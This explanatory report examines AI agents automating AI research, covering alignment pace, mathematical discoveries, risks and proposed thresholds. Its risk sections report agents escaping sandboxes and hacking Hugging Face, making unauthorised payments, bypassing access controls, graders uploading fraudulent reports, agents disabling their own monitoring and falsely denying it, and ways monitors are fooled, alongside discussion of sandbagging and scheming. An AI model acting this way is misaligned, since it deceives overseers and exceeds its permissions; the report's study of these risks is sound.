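If new generations of models arrive twice as often, an alignment team has to work twice as fast just to do as much work on each generation as before.

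How much agents help depends on how much of the work they can do. The table assumes that they speed up part of the work tenfold and don't affect the rest, and that each generation needs both parts in the same proportions as before.

| Share of alignment work that agents speed up | Overall speed-up | Work done in three months, in months at the old speed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 4.1 |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 5.5 |
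| 70% | 2.7 times | 8.1 |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 15.8 |

If agents double the pace of model development, an alignment team that once had six months to work on each generation of models might have only three. If agents can help with only half of the alignment work, the other half still takes three months, so the team could finish on time only if agents did their half instantly. The difficulty of measuring alignment progress could therefore decide whether the team keeps up, because it limits how much of the work agents can help with. More capable models might also need more alignment work. If each generation needed 50% more, the team would have to work three times as fast as before to keep up.

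If METR is right about Anthropic's pace, a gain in capabilities that used to take six months now takes about three. There is no comparable public estimate for alignment research. Leike mentions an informal poll from around November 2025, in which Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. Giving up 25% implies an uplift of 1.33, because 75 people with the tools would do as much as 100 without them. Giving up 10% implies about 1.1. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the poll is weak evidence of the current uplift. To measure it, companies could test agents on both safety and capabilities research and ask staff in both areas how much AI helps them, as Alan Chan's group recommends.

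Slow experiments could also hold back alignment research. Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas because each needed only half an hour of training, but some dangerous behaviour may appear only when a model has worked on a task for days. With five chips, 150 half-hour experiments take 15 hours. If each experiment took two days, all 150 would take 60 days, two thirds of a three-month generation. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. They propose training models to predict which experiments are worth running.

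Recent experience is more encouraging. Leike reports that Claude models behaved much better in automated audits in November 2025 than in May, even as their capabilities grew, and that fairly simple changes to training almost eliminated one serious kind of misbehaviour in those tests. Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. A company whose alignment research was falling behind could also move staff and chips into it or delay the next model. Carlsmith thinks such restraint would remain important even with excellent automated researchers, because they would need time to do the work.

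### Relying on models whose alignment is in doubt

Developers want agents to automate alignment research and so help make AI trustworthy, but they can't safely rely on that research unless the agents are already trustworthy. A misaligned agent might sabotage the research or "sandbag" by holding back its best ideas.

The usual proposal is for people to establish that one model is safe, use it to help check a slightly more capable successor, then use that successor to help check the next model. Mistakes can accumulate. If each check had a 95% chance of being right, and the checks were independent, the chance that ten in a row were right would be only 60%. In practice the checks wouldn't be independent, because a scheming model that passed one check could help the next scheming model pass.

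Leike argues that the first automated researcher only has to be about as good as human researchers. Alignment researchers could still follow its work because it would be in their own field. This makes the first step much easier, but later steps of the plan depend on research that people may not be able to follow.

Carlsmith suggests first using agents to run a huge number of experiments that people can check, on the problem of how to check agents' work. For example, they could study how to detect scheming, or whether a model that is honest on tasks people can check stays honest on tasks they can't. Developers would then use the results to automate conceptual research. Scheming might never arise in the models they need, or developers might find and remove it. Otherwise, they could try to get good research out of scheming models by checking every result very strictly, an option Carlsmith finds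 "quite scary".

Another approach is to measure how often bad research gets past the reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues propose telling an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, then counting how many a team of people and other agents can find. They would also test agents on research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, so the right answers are known. Both tests would replace some trust with a measured error rate, though neither proves that an agent is safe. Bowkis and colleagues are less confident in debate, in which two AIs argue over an answer until a person can settle it by judging one small point. Debate works best when a conclusion follows logically from its parts, but a safety assessment has to weigh many uncertain results that may share the same flaw.

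Cotton-Barratt describes a more radical possibility, in which a model that already cares about being aligned helps to direct its own training. That would use all of the model's abilities, but someone would first have to establish that it really cared.

Developers could also look inside the model for evidence that doesn't depend on its written output. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of how neural networks work. In a statement of 3 December 2026, Lindsey says the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into readable text is proving tractable.

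Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so an agent's notes are becoming a less complete record of how it reached a result. Anthropic already uses monitors based on translation tools in its working systems. But according to Lindsey, the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard, so developers who use agents for alignment research still have to check the research itself.

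## Whether the gains reach other sciences

OpenAI's MLE-bench paper expresses hope that agents will speed up fields such as healthcare, climate science and AI safety. If agents speed up AI research, better general models such as Claude and GPT would arrive sooner, and scientists in every field could use them. Agents could also build specialised models for each field, like AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Building such a model is machine-learning research, so a biologist with a good agent might not need a machine-learning team.

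Specialised models are already widespread. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, counted more than 2,600 of them, with uses from predicting protein structures to forecasting the weather. The scientists it surveyed used these models about as much as they used coding assistants. General models mostly help with coding, analysis and writing, while specialised ones supply predictions and data, so progress in either kind makes the other more useful.

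The count doesn't show how many of these models agents helped to build. The AIDE² agent did well on a weather-forecasting benchmark, which suggests that agents could do more of this work, but agents can't train a model on measurements that haven't been made. AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades working out, and few fields have data like that. There is much more evidence about what general models have done for science, especially in 2026.

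### Public records of discoveries

In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used agents to collect public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, then looked for a change in the rate of discovery around January 2026. This method counts every discovery, whether or not anyone credits AI, so it includes discoveries by people who worked faster because of AI. But it can't separate AI's effect from other causes of a change.

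Work sped up most clearly in cybersecurity, where researchers look for flaws that an attacker could exploit. The table covers cURL, a program that transfers data over the internet; OpenSSL, which encrypts that data; the Firefox browser; and Microsoft's products.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Share of 2026 flaws linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
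| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1% |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a similar jump in severe flaws around late March, when Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic says engineers with no security training asked the model to find a flaw overnight and had a working attack by morning. So AI probably caused much of the rise, though the low shares for Firefox and Microsoft mean other causes may have contributed, such as companies spending more on looking for flaws.

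The number of disclosed flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers are known to have used rose by 10%, according to the security company VulnCheck. Many of the newly disclosed flaws may be unimportant, or attackers may not have used them yet, since attacks often come months or years after disclosure.

In mathematics, METR thought an acceleration was likely but hard to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server doubled between January and July, but more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. Lists of open problems are a better guide, though most are too short to show a trend. The longest, a collection of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, has no reliable historical baseline. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 Erdős problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but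 some had been solved years earlier without the list's maintainer knowing.

The third group contained seven records of progress in algorithms, including the NanoGPT speedrun, and none showed a clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish, for example, kept gaining about 50 rating points a year. METR found the lack of acceleration puzzling, because other researchers had reported that a simple AI system improved on the best known solution to every optimisation problem they tried. People may have spent less on AI in this area, or the problems may be harder for AI. AI companies also have good reason to keep better training algorithms secret, so public records are weak evidence of how fast the companies are progressing.

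One of the seven records has since improved sharply. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes roughly n^ω operations when n is very large, and mathematicians have spent decades trying to lower ω (omega). Six improvements after 2010 lowered it by only 0.0024, to 2.3713. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that lowers it to 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large. *Open No More* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) reports that the proof passed the proof checker Lean. The result doesn't necessarily make AI training faster, because ω describes how the number of operations grows as matrices get ever larger, and an algorithm with a low ω can still be slow on the matrices people use.

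### Hundreds of open problems

The matrix result was part of a release covering 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. They put the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost per solved problem would be about eleven times higher, which is still little compared with a mathematician's salary.

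djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than between 1992 and 2025 combined. The earlier record for a full year was four. They include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal Claude models. How often papers mention a problem is an imperfect measure of its importance, but a count that goes back to 1992 provides the kind of baseline that the Erdős list lacks.

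AI can do more than find counterexamples, which can be easier than proving a general statement. Among the 300 most discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in OpenAI's October release.

Some of the results also undermine earlier work. Since 1999, computer scientists had used the exponential-time hypothesis, an unproved claim about how long certain logic puzzles must take to solve, to show that many other problems were hard too. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) describes how OpenAI disproved the hypothesis in October with a much faster algorithm. Researchers now have to recheck every result that assumed it.

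### A new algorithm for linear programming

Suppose a bakery wants to know how many loaves and cakes to make with limited flour, eggs and oven time. If the ingredients, oven time and profit per loaf and per cake stay the same however many it makes, finding the most profitable plan is a linear programming problem. Airlines solve much larger versions to plan schedules, and factories do so to plan production.

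Since Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method in 1979, mathematicians have known how to solve any such problem in "weakly polynomial" time. The number of arithmetic steps is at most a polynomial in three quantities:

- n, the number of limits, such as the supply of flour
- d, the number of things to decide, such as how many loaves to make
- L, the number of binary digits needed to write down all the data

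The dependence on L is strange because the method may need more steps if the bakery weighs its flour as 10.482913 kilograms instead of 10.5, even though the products and ingredients haven't changed. The number of steps in a "strongly polynomial" algorithm would depend only on n and d. For decades nobody knew whether one existed. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls this one of the two big open problems in optimisation. OpenAI released such an algorithm on 24 November 2026.

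On the same day, OpenAI also settled the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The possible plans in a linear programming problem form a many-sided shape, with a best plan at one of its corners. The widely used simplex method walks from corner to corner along the edges, so it can be fast in every case only if a short path always exists. The conjecture was that one always does, and OpenAI's proof, which was checked in Lean, shows that this is false. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls leading an open online collaboration on the conjecture in 2010 and another on the sunflower conjecture five years later. Both problems remained open until OpenAI's November release.

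These are major theoretical advances, but they may not help the bakery. The smallest shape in the Hirsch disproof has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, and real simplex programs use shortcuts that the conjecture doesn't cover. A strongly polynomial algorithm comes with a guarantee about how its running time grows, but it may not beat existing software on everyday problems. The speed of Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, was one of the flat records in METR's study, and it could stay flat despite both results.

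### How much automated AI research contributed

The mathematical results show what AI can do for science, but not how much of that ability depended on agents speeding up AI research. To find that out, someone would have to estimate when equally capable models would have arrived without the agents' help.

METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress rose 1.9-fold with AI and would have risen about 1.2-fold without it. If those rates held for a year, the same progress would have taken roughly seven months longer without AI. So if a proof needed only a good enough model, automated research brought it forward by about seven months. The gain is smaller if AI's share of the acceleration is smaller than METR estimates.

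OpenAI's record suggests that a wave of discoveries doesn't require faster AI research. Its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have stayed on their earlier trend, yet those models solved hundreds of open problems in a few months. Steady progress can have sudden effects if many problems need about the same level of ability. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also seem to have reached that level at about the same time. On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof that VP and VNP differ, which resolves an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). OpenAI released its own proof later that day, with a slightly weaker bound.

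### More ideas than scientists can test

Most scientists can't finish their work on a computer. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection.

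Checking AI's work also uses up some of the time saved. Of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it on checking and 46% spent more than a quarter. A scientist who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them on checking still gains more than five. The survey recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. The hours are respondents' own estimates, which may be as unreliable as the programmers' estimates were in METR's 2025 trial.

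*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific use of ChatGPT. Speeding up these tasks helps, but it doesn't free up laboratory equipment. Suppose a laboratory thinks of four good ideas a month and can test four. If AI doubles the number of ideas but the laboratory can still test only four a month, after a year it has 48 untested ideas and has made no more discoveries than it would have without AI.

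AI could still help by choosing better experiments. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where physical experiments limit the speed of research, AI can compare hypotheses with earlier results on a scale no person could match, and so improve the design of the next experiment. If AI raised the share of ideas that work from one in ten to one in five, a laboratory would make twice as many discoveries with the same equipment.

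It is uncertain whether AI can help scientists choose better hypotheses to test. In Si and colleagues' studies, AI's ideas lost their early advantage over human ideas once people had tried them out. Codreanu, interviewed by Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, is optimistic that AI can help to rank hypotheses, but says the survey didn't examine the quality of hypotheses. About half of the scientists surveyed also said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, which might succeed more often but produce less important results.

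### Proofs and clinical trials

Mathematics has almost none of these delays. Lean can check a finished proof step by step, and 42% of the results in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean proof. People still have to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the one mathematicians cared about. They can also find errors in the other proofs quickly. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

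Machine-learning researchers, like those in other fields that work entirely on computers, can test their ideas without a laboratory, so machine learning could speed up long before biology does. All of these computer-based fields may still run short of computing power or good data.

Medicine is at the other extreme. Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, identified a candidate treatment for dry macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that Robin took hours to do reading and analysis that would normally take a team weeks or months. But researchers still have to find out whether a candidate drug is safe and effective, which usually takes years of clinical trials. If a drug takes two years to discover and eight to test, instant discovery would cut the total only from ten years to eight.

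Robots could shorten some of the laboratory work. The Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be extremely expensive.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has nevertheless predicted that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) is cautious about such forecasts. Developing any single drug ten times faster is very unlikely if its trials take as long as they do now. Medicine as a whole could advance faster if researchers chose candidates that fail less often or, given enough patients, doctors and money, tested many more drugs at once. Parallel trials help less when researchers need one trial's result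 to decide what to try next. Codreanu expects that researchers will still need to run clinical tests and repeat experiments even if models become very good, at least in the short and medium term.

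## Evidence on the risks

The MLE-bench paper warned that AI companies might build models capable of catastrophic harm before learning to secure and control them. Automated research could contribute to this by leaving less time to develop safeguards, by letting a flawed model influence its successors, by producing more work than people can check, or by putting important decisions in fewer hands. Each of these possibilities involves several steps, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the others. Most of the evidence so far is about the early steps, such as how today's agents behave and how quickly companies notice. Claims about the later steps are predictions about more capable models.

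### Less time for safeguards

Faster research can be dangerous even if safety research speeds up just as much as capabilities research. Suppose AI models will be able to help build a biological weapon in 24 months. A safeguard against this needs 18 months of research, then four months for people to test and deploy it, so it will be ready two months early. If agents double the speed of all research, the capability arrives after 12 months. The safeguard then takes nine months of research but still needs four months of testing and deployment, so it comes a month late.

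In its primer on automated research, the AI Security Institute describes the risk that capabilities useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons could arrive sooner and outpace the work of measuring them, assessing the risks and testing safeguards. Governments may be slower still. Alan Chan and colleagues at GovAI note that understanding a new technology and responding to it already takes years. Rapid progress could also push governments into hasty or unenforceable restrictions, though it might equally persuade them to act sooner.

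The overall effect depends on which kinds of work speed up most. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI forecasting, which could help predict when and how malicious actors might use weapons of mass destruction. If forecasting is easier to automate than the skills needed to make such weapons, faster research would leave people better defended at any given level of danger. The difficulty of measuring safety could have the opposite effect.

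The incidents of 2026 show how far safeguards can lag. Scientific American reported that in July an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated security test, got online and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then set up a public page listing unauthorised actions by its agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 incidents by mid-October. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

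On 26 June, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it. OpenAI discovered this in September and published the case in October, when its flagship was already the next model, GPT-6 Astra. If models improve twice as fast as before, as METR estimates Anthropic's do, a three-month delay in finding a problem matters as much as a six-month delay used to. But poor monitoring could have caused this delay at any pace of progress, so the case doesn't show that automated research has already made safeguards arrive late.

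Companies can also slow down despite competition. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was delaying Astra because hackers might use it to overwhelm defenders, and that Anthropic had stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI had paused Astra's training for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold while it built new safeguards. "I think it is a good time to slow down," Altman said, as quoted on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. However, both companies acted after their agents had escaped from tests, and waiting for an incident is safe only if the first serious one does limited damage.

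### Flaws that pass to the next model

The more of the research AI does, the more each generation of models shapes the next, as the AI Security Institute notes. A flaw could then spread in four steps:

1. A model has a flaw that its developer hasn't noticed, such as a habit of cheating on hard tasks.
2. The developer uses the model to help train its successor, for example by writing training examples or grading answers.
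3. The flaw distorts this work, so the successor learns it too.
4. The successor helps to train the model after it, and the flaw persists or gets worse.

All of this can happen without the model intending it. A model with hidden aims could also distort the work on purpose, which would be harder to detect because the model would try to conceal it.

There is already evidence for the first two steps, and some for the third. In another of OpenAI's cases, an agent got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital data. A second AI model that was grading the agent's work marked some of the resulting answers as correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks earlier failures of this kind may explain the Hugging Face breach. He wrote in September that if a grader misses the cheating and rewards it, "such cheats become more likely next time".

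A simple calculation shows why hard tasks make this worse. Suppose that a correct answer earns one point in training, and that a cheating agent always produces an answer that looks correct. If the grader gives no points for cheating it notices, cheating pays better than honest work unless:

share of cheating the grader catches > 1 − honest success rate

The last column of the table shows what happens if the grader instead takes away a point for each case it catches.

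| Honest success rate | Share the grader must catch, with no penalty | Share it must catch, with a one-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 30% | 70% | 35% |
| 5% | 95% | 48% |

Bengio's explanation fits those given by the two companies. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the companies put much of the blame for the summer's incidents on small operational mistakes that gave agents internet access, and on tasks so difficult that agents cheated. Philip Torr, an engineering professor at Oxford, likewise told Scientific American that the Hugging Face breach showed "the problem of misspecified goals". But only the companies can examine the training runs, so Bengio's explanation remains a hypothesis.

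OpenAI's most recent case on the October list is more directly about AI research. On 6 October, one of its automated graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings from an evaluation. A company that relied on such reports to decide which version of a model to keep could unknowingly choose the wrong one.

Nobody has yet shown a misaligned aim passing through several generations of a company's models. A developer that discovers a bad grader can replace it and retrain the affected model. OpenAI says it has improved its grading and now monitors all of its reinforcement learning and evaluations for misalignment. People also still choose research priorities and judge results. To corrupt its successor on purpose, a model would have to influence a large project without being noticed by the people and other AIs working on it. Today's agents are poor at this kind of long-term deception.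 These safeguards will weaken if agents get better at deception while people hand over more of the work.

### More work than people can check

Chan and colleagues describe the third risk as an oversight gap. By oversight they mean understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for instance by reviewing agents' code for errors. The gap is:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

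They also define oversight capacity, which is how much oversight a company could achieve with its staff, expertise and tools. Suppose a team has 100 experiments to check each week. Its researchers could check 80 but check only 60, so the gap is 40. Agents then double the number of experiments to 200, and new tools raise the number the researchers could check to 180. If they check only 120, the gap doubles to 80, even though capacity has grown faster than the work.

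OpenAI had unused capacity of this kind before the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged agents on 27 June that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. Another team had seen an agent using the message board a month earlier. Since the tool had worked, better tools alone wouldn't have prevented the breach.

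Automation could narrow or widen the gap, as the table shows with examples from Chan and colleagues.

| | Could narrow the gap | Could widen the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight needed | Capable agents may make fewer errors than people | Agents produce more work, may game their scores, and raise the stakes of each decision |
| Oversight capacity | Agents leave detailed logs, and automated tools can check them | Results become harder to understand, and researchers lose hands-on knowledge |
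| Oversight achieved | Researchers have more time for checking | Under time pressure, people supervise less carefully |

One advantage of agents is that they log every command and usually much of their reasoning, whereas a human researcher may never write down why they dropped an experiment. Companies can also monitor agents constantly, which few employees would accept. Chan and colleagues compare this with modern programming languages, which let people write far more complicated software than before while keeping it roughly under control.

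Automated checking also scales well. In March 2026, according to AINews, OpenAI was using GPT-5.4 to review tens of millions of records of its coding agents' work and flag misbehaviour within 30 minutes. The system found every incident that employees had reported, plus others they had missed. But people still have to examine the alerts, and a monitor that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of 20 million records would give them 20,000 false alarms. A monitor may also share the flaws of the agents it checks, especially if both run on the same model.

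OpenAI was slow to discover the May and June incidents, but that doesn't contradict these results, because the company extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation only afterwards.

A growing gap isn't always dangerous. In the example above, 80 unchecked experiments might not matter if all were small tests of learning rates. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about AI control in general: safeguards may still have enough margin as the gap widens, and an arrangement may be unsafe even if the gap stays the same. The size of the gap therefore matters less than what agents could do in the work that goes unchecked.

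### Agents inside four AI companies

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026, examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them.

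METR first examined what the agents could do, using six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks and information from the companies. When results were easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

METR then looked at whether agents would try to do harm. Faced with hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken an extreme action to gain long-term power. So the motive it found was mostly a determination to complete tasks.

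Finally, a METR researcher tested the safeguards at Anthropic by spending several weeks inside the company playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Models at the time had to write out their reasoning on hard problems, so evading the monitors would have been much harder for them.

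METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 examples of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both deception and exceeding permissions. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

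These numbers don't measure how often agents misbehave. METR chose 18 of the cases from its own tests because they were interesting, and two came from companies that shared them anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, 21 from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. That difference may only reflect how much each company published. METR also can't rule out far more serious incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

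Earlier in 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki, which shows that this is a realistic concern. Nolan (2026) writes in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and that employees had known for weeks.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

OpenAI's later cases include the behaviour that was missing from METR's list. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents that OpenAI published on 20 October. On 3 October, an agent doing a repair turned off automatic alerts to the security team. It treated an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the second incident, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent moving a program to a new system removed its connection to the monitor so that the program would match a reference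 version. The agent then falsely told the user that it hadn't removed the monitor.

Both agents considered whether they should keep the safeguards, then interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI says this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were too determined to finish their tasks, but that it has no satisfying explanation yet. Over-persistence fits the first case well but the second less well, because a false denial did not help move the program.

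OpenAI found and published these cases within about three weeks, compared with months for most of the earlier ones, which suggests that its monitoring has improved. There is also no sign that either agent was trying to escape oversight for some further purpose. But even if an agent switches off an alert for an innocent reason, the company could miss a later mistake by another agent.

More reassuringly, METR judged that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but that judgement doesn't cover Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

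### Models that are harder to monitor

Monitors can examine an agent's actions, its written reasoning (its chain of thought), or both. In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that written reasoning offered a unique chance to spot an intention to misbehave, but that the chance might not last. For a while it seemed to be lasting, as OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported in March 2026 that leading models had little control over what their reasoning revealed.

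Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) were less optimistic. In *Loss of Oversight*, published in May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews and warned that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode unless developers acted. The institute has since tracked these foundations in its tests of new models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

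One of these properties is the need to write reasoning down. The researchers measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without any written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. This weakens one of the main reasons METR had given in the spring for expecting monitoring to work. But a 40-minute mathematics problem is far simpler than planning a rogue deployment, and a model might still need to write that plan down.

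Models are also getting better at leaving things out of their reasoning when researchers ask them to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models leave things out without being asked.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) helps explain these changes. Models that are better at predicting text after pretraining are also better at reasoning without writing it down, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give models more control over what they write. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more intelligent. Automated research could unintentionally speed this up, because agents that improve pretraining or generate training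 data may also make the next model harder to monitor.

The institute also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what an agent can do. The monitor had access only to the models' actions. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. A newer model, which the institute identifies only by a code name, did so in 32% of its attempts.

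The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try to escape. Across all runs, it escaped unnoticed in about 16%. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly all of the attempts that needed the most complicated steps. The test therefore measures what a model can do when someone tells it to escape, and provides little evidence of how often a released model would try.

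These findings make the trend more worrying than the current level of risk. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI considers monitoring still useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. It also notes that developers commonly use one leading model to monitor another, so better models should make better monitors too. It is unclear whether monitors improve as quickly as the agents they watch.

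### Decisions in fewer hands

A company that wants to build something dangerous currently needs many researchers, some of whom might object, resign or warn the public. If agents did the research, a handful of people could make the same decisions with few internal or external checks. Chan and colleagues see this as a loss of oversight by society, which could happen even if the company's leaders controlled their agents perfectly.

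This mechanism has the weakest evidence of the four, because people still direct research at the leading companies. Chan and colleagues suggest watching for it by tracking how many researchers companies employ, how senior those researchers are, and what agents are allowed to do without human approval.

Recent reporting shows how employees help inform the public. Reuters' story about the German wiki included comments from unnamed OpenAI staff. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their employers could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Employees' fears don't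 measure risk, but the public would know less about the disagreement if agents had replaced these employees.

Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. This would make it harder for criminals to misuse the models but would give a few companies sole use of the best automated researchers. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. METR's Frontier Risk Report supports this, since the rogue deployments it examined would start inside the companies.

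Competition limits the power of any one company for now. OpenAI and Anthropic's same-day proofs about VP and VNP suggest that neither is far ahead, at least in mathematics. Competition would limit them less if one company's research began to sustain its own acceleration before the other's did, because even a lead of a few months could then grow quickly.

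## Proposed thresholds and expert forecasts

If one company's research began to sustain its own acceleration, the company and governments would have to notice in time to act. AI companies, evaluators and economists have proposed five events as the turning point to watch for.

| Event | Measure | Who uses it | Main weakness | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents match researchers on tests | Scores on research tasks, or the budget at which agents and people do equally well | OpenAI, METR | Tests supply the problem and the score, which researchers often have to work out themselves | Partly reached: agents do better on small budgets and worse on large ones |
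| Progress doubles its pace | Yearly rise in capability scores | Anthropic; Google DeepMind has a similar level | Scores rise late, and the cause is hard to isolate | About 1.9 times at Anthropic, by METR's estimate; Anthropic counts its threshold as met |
| Full automation | Whether AI could replace a company's researchers at similar cost | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Much of the acceleration could come earlier | Not reached |
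| Self-sustaining acceleration | Whether each improvement helps the next by more than the next has become harder | Economists | Nobody has measured the effort response directly | Probably not reached |
| Faster growth of the whole economy | Output and productivity growth that keeps rising for years | Economists | Gives very late warning | Not reached |

A company can test a model's research ability within days of training it, but a high score doesn't show that research will speed up. A lasting rise in economic growth would be much better evidence, but it would come too late to be a warning. The leading AI companies have mostly chosen a faster pace of progress and full automation as their thresholds, and their definitions of both vary from company to company.

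### Anthropic's definition

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic can meet its threshold for automated AI research in two ways. One is to have models that could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", which has four conditions:

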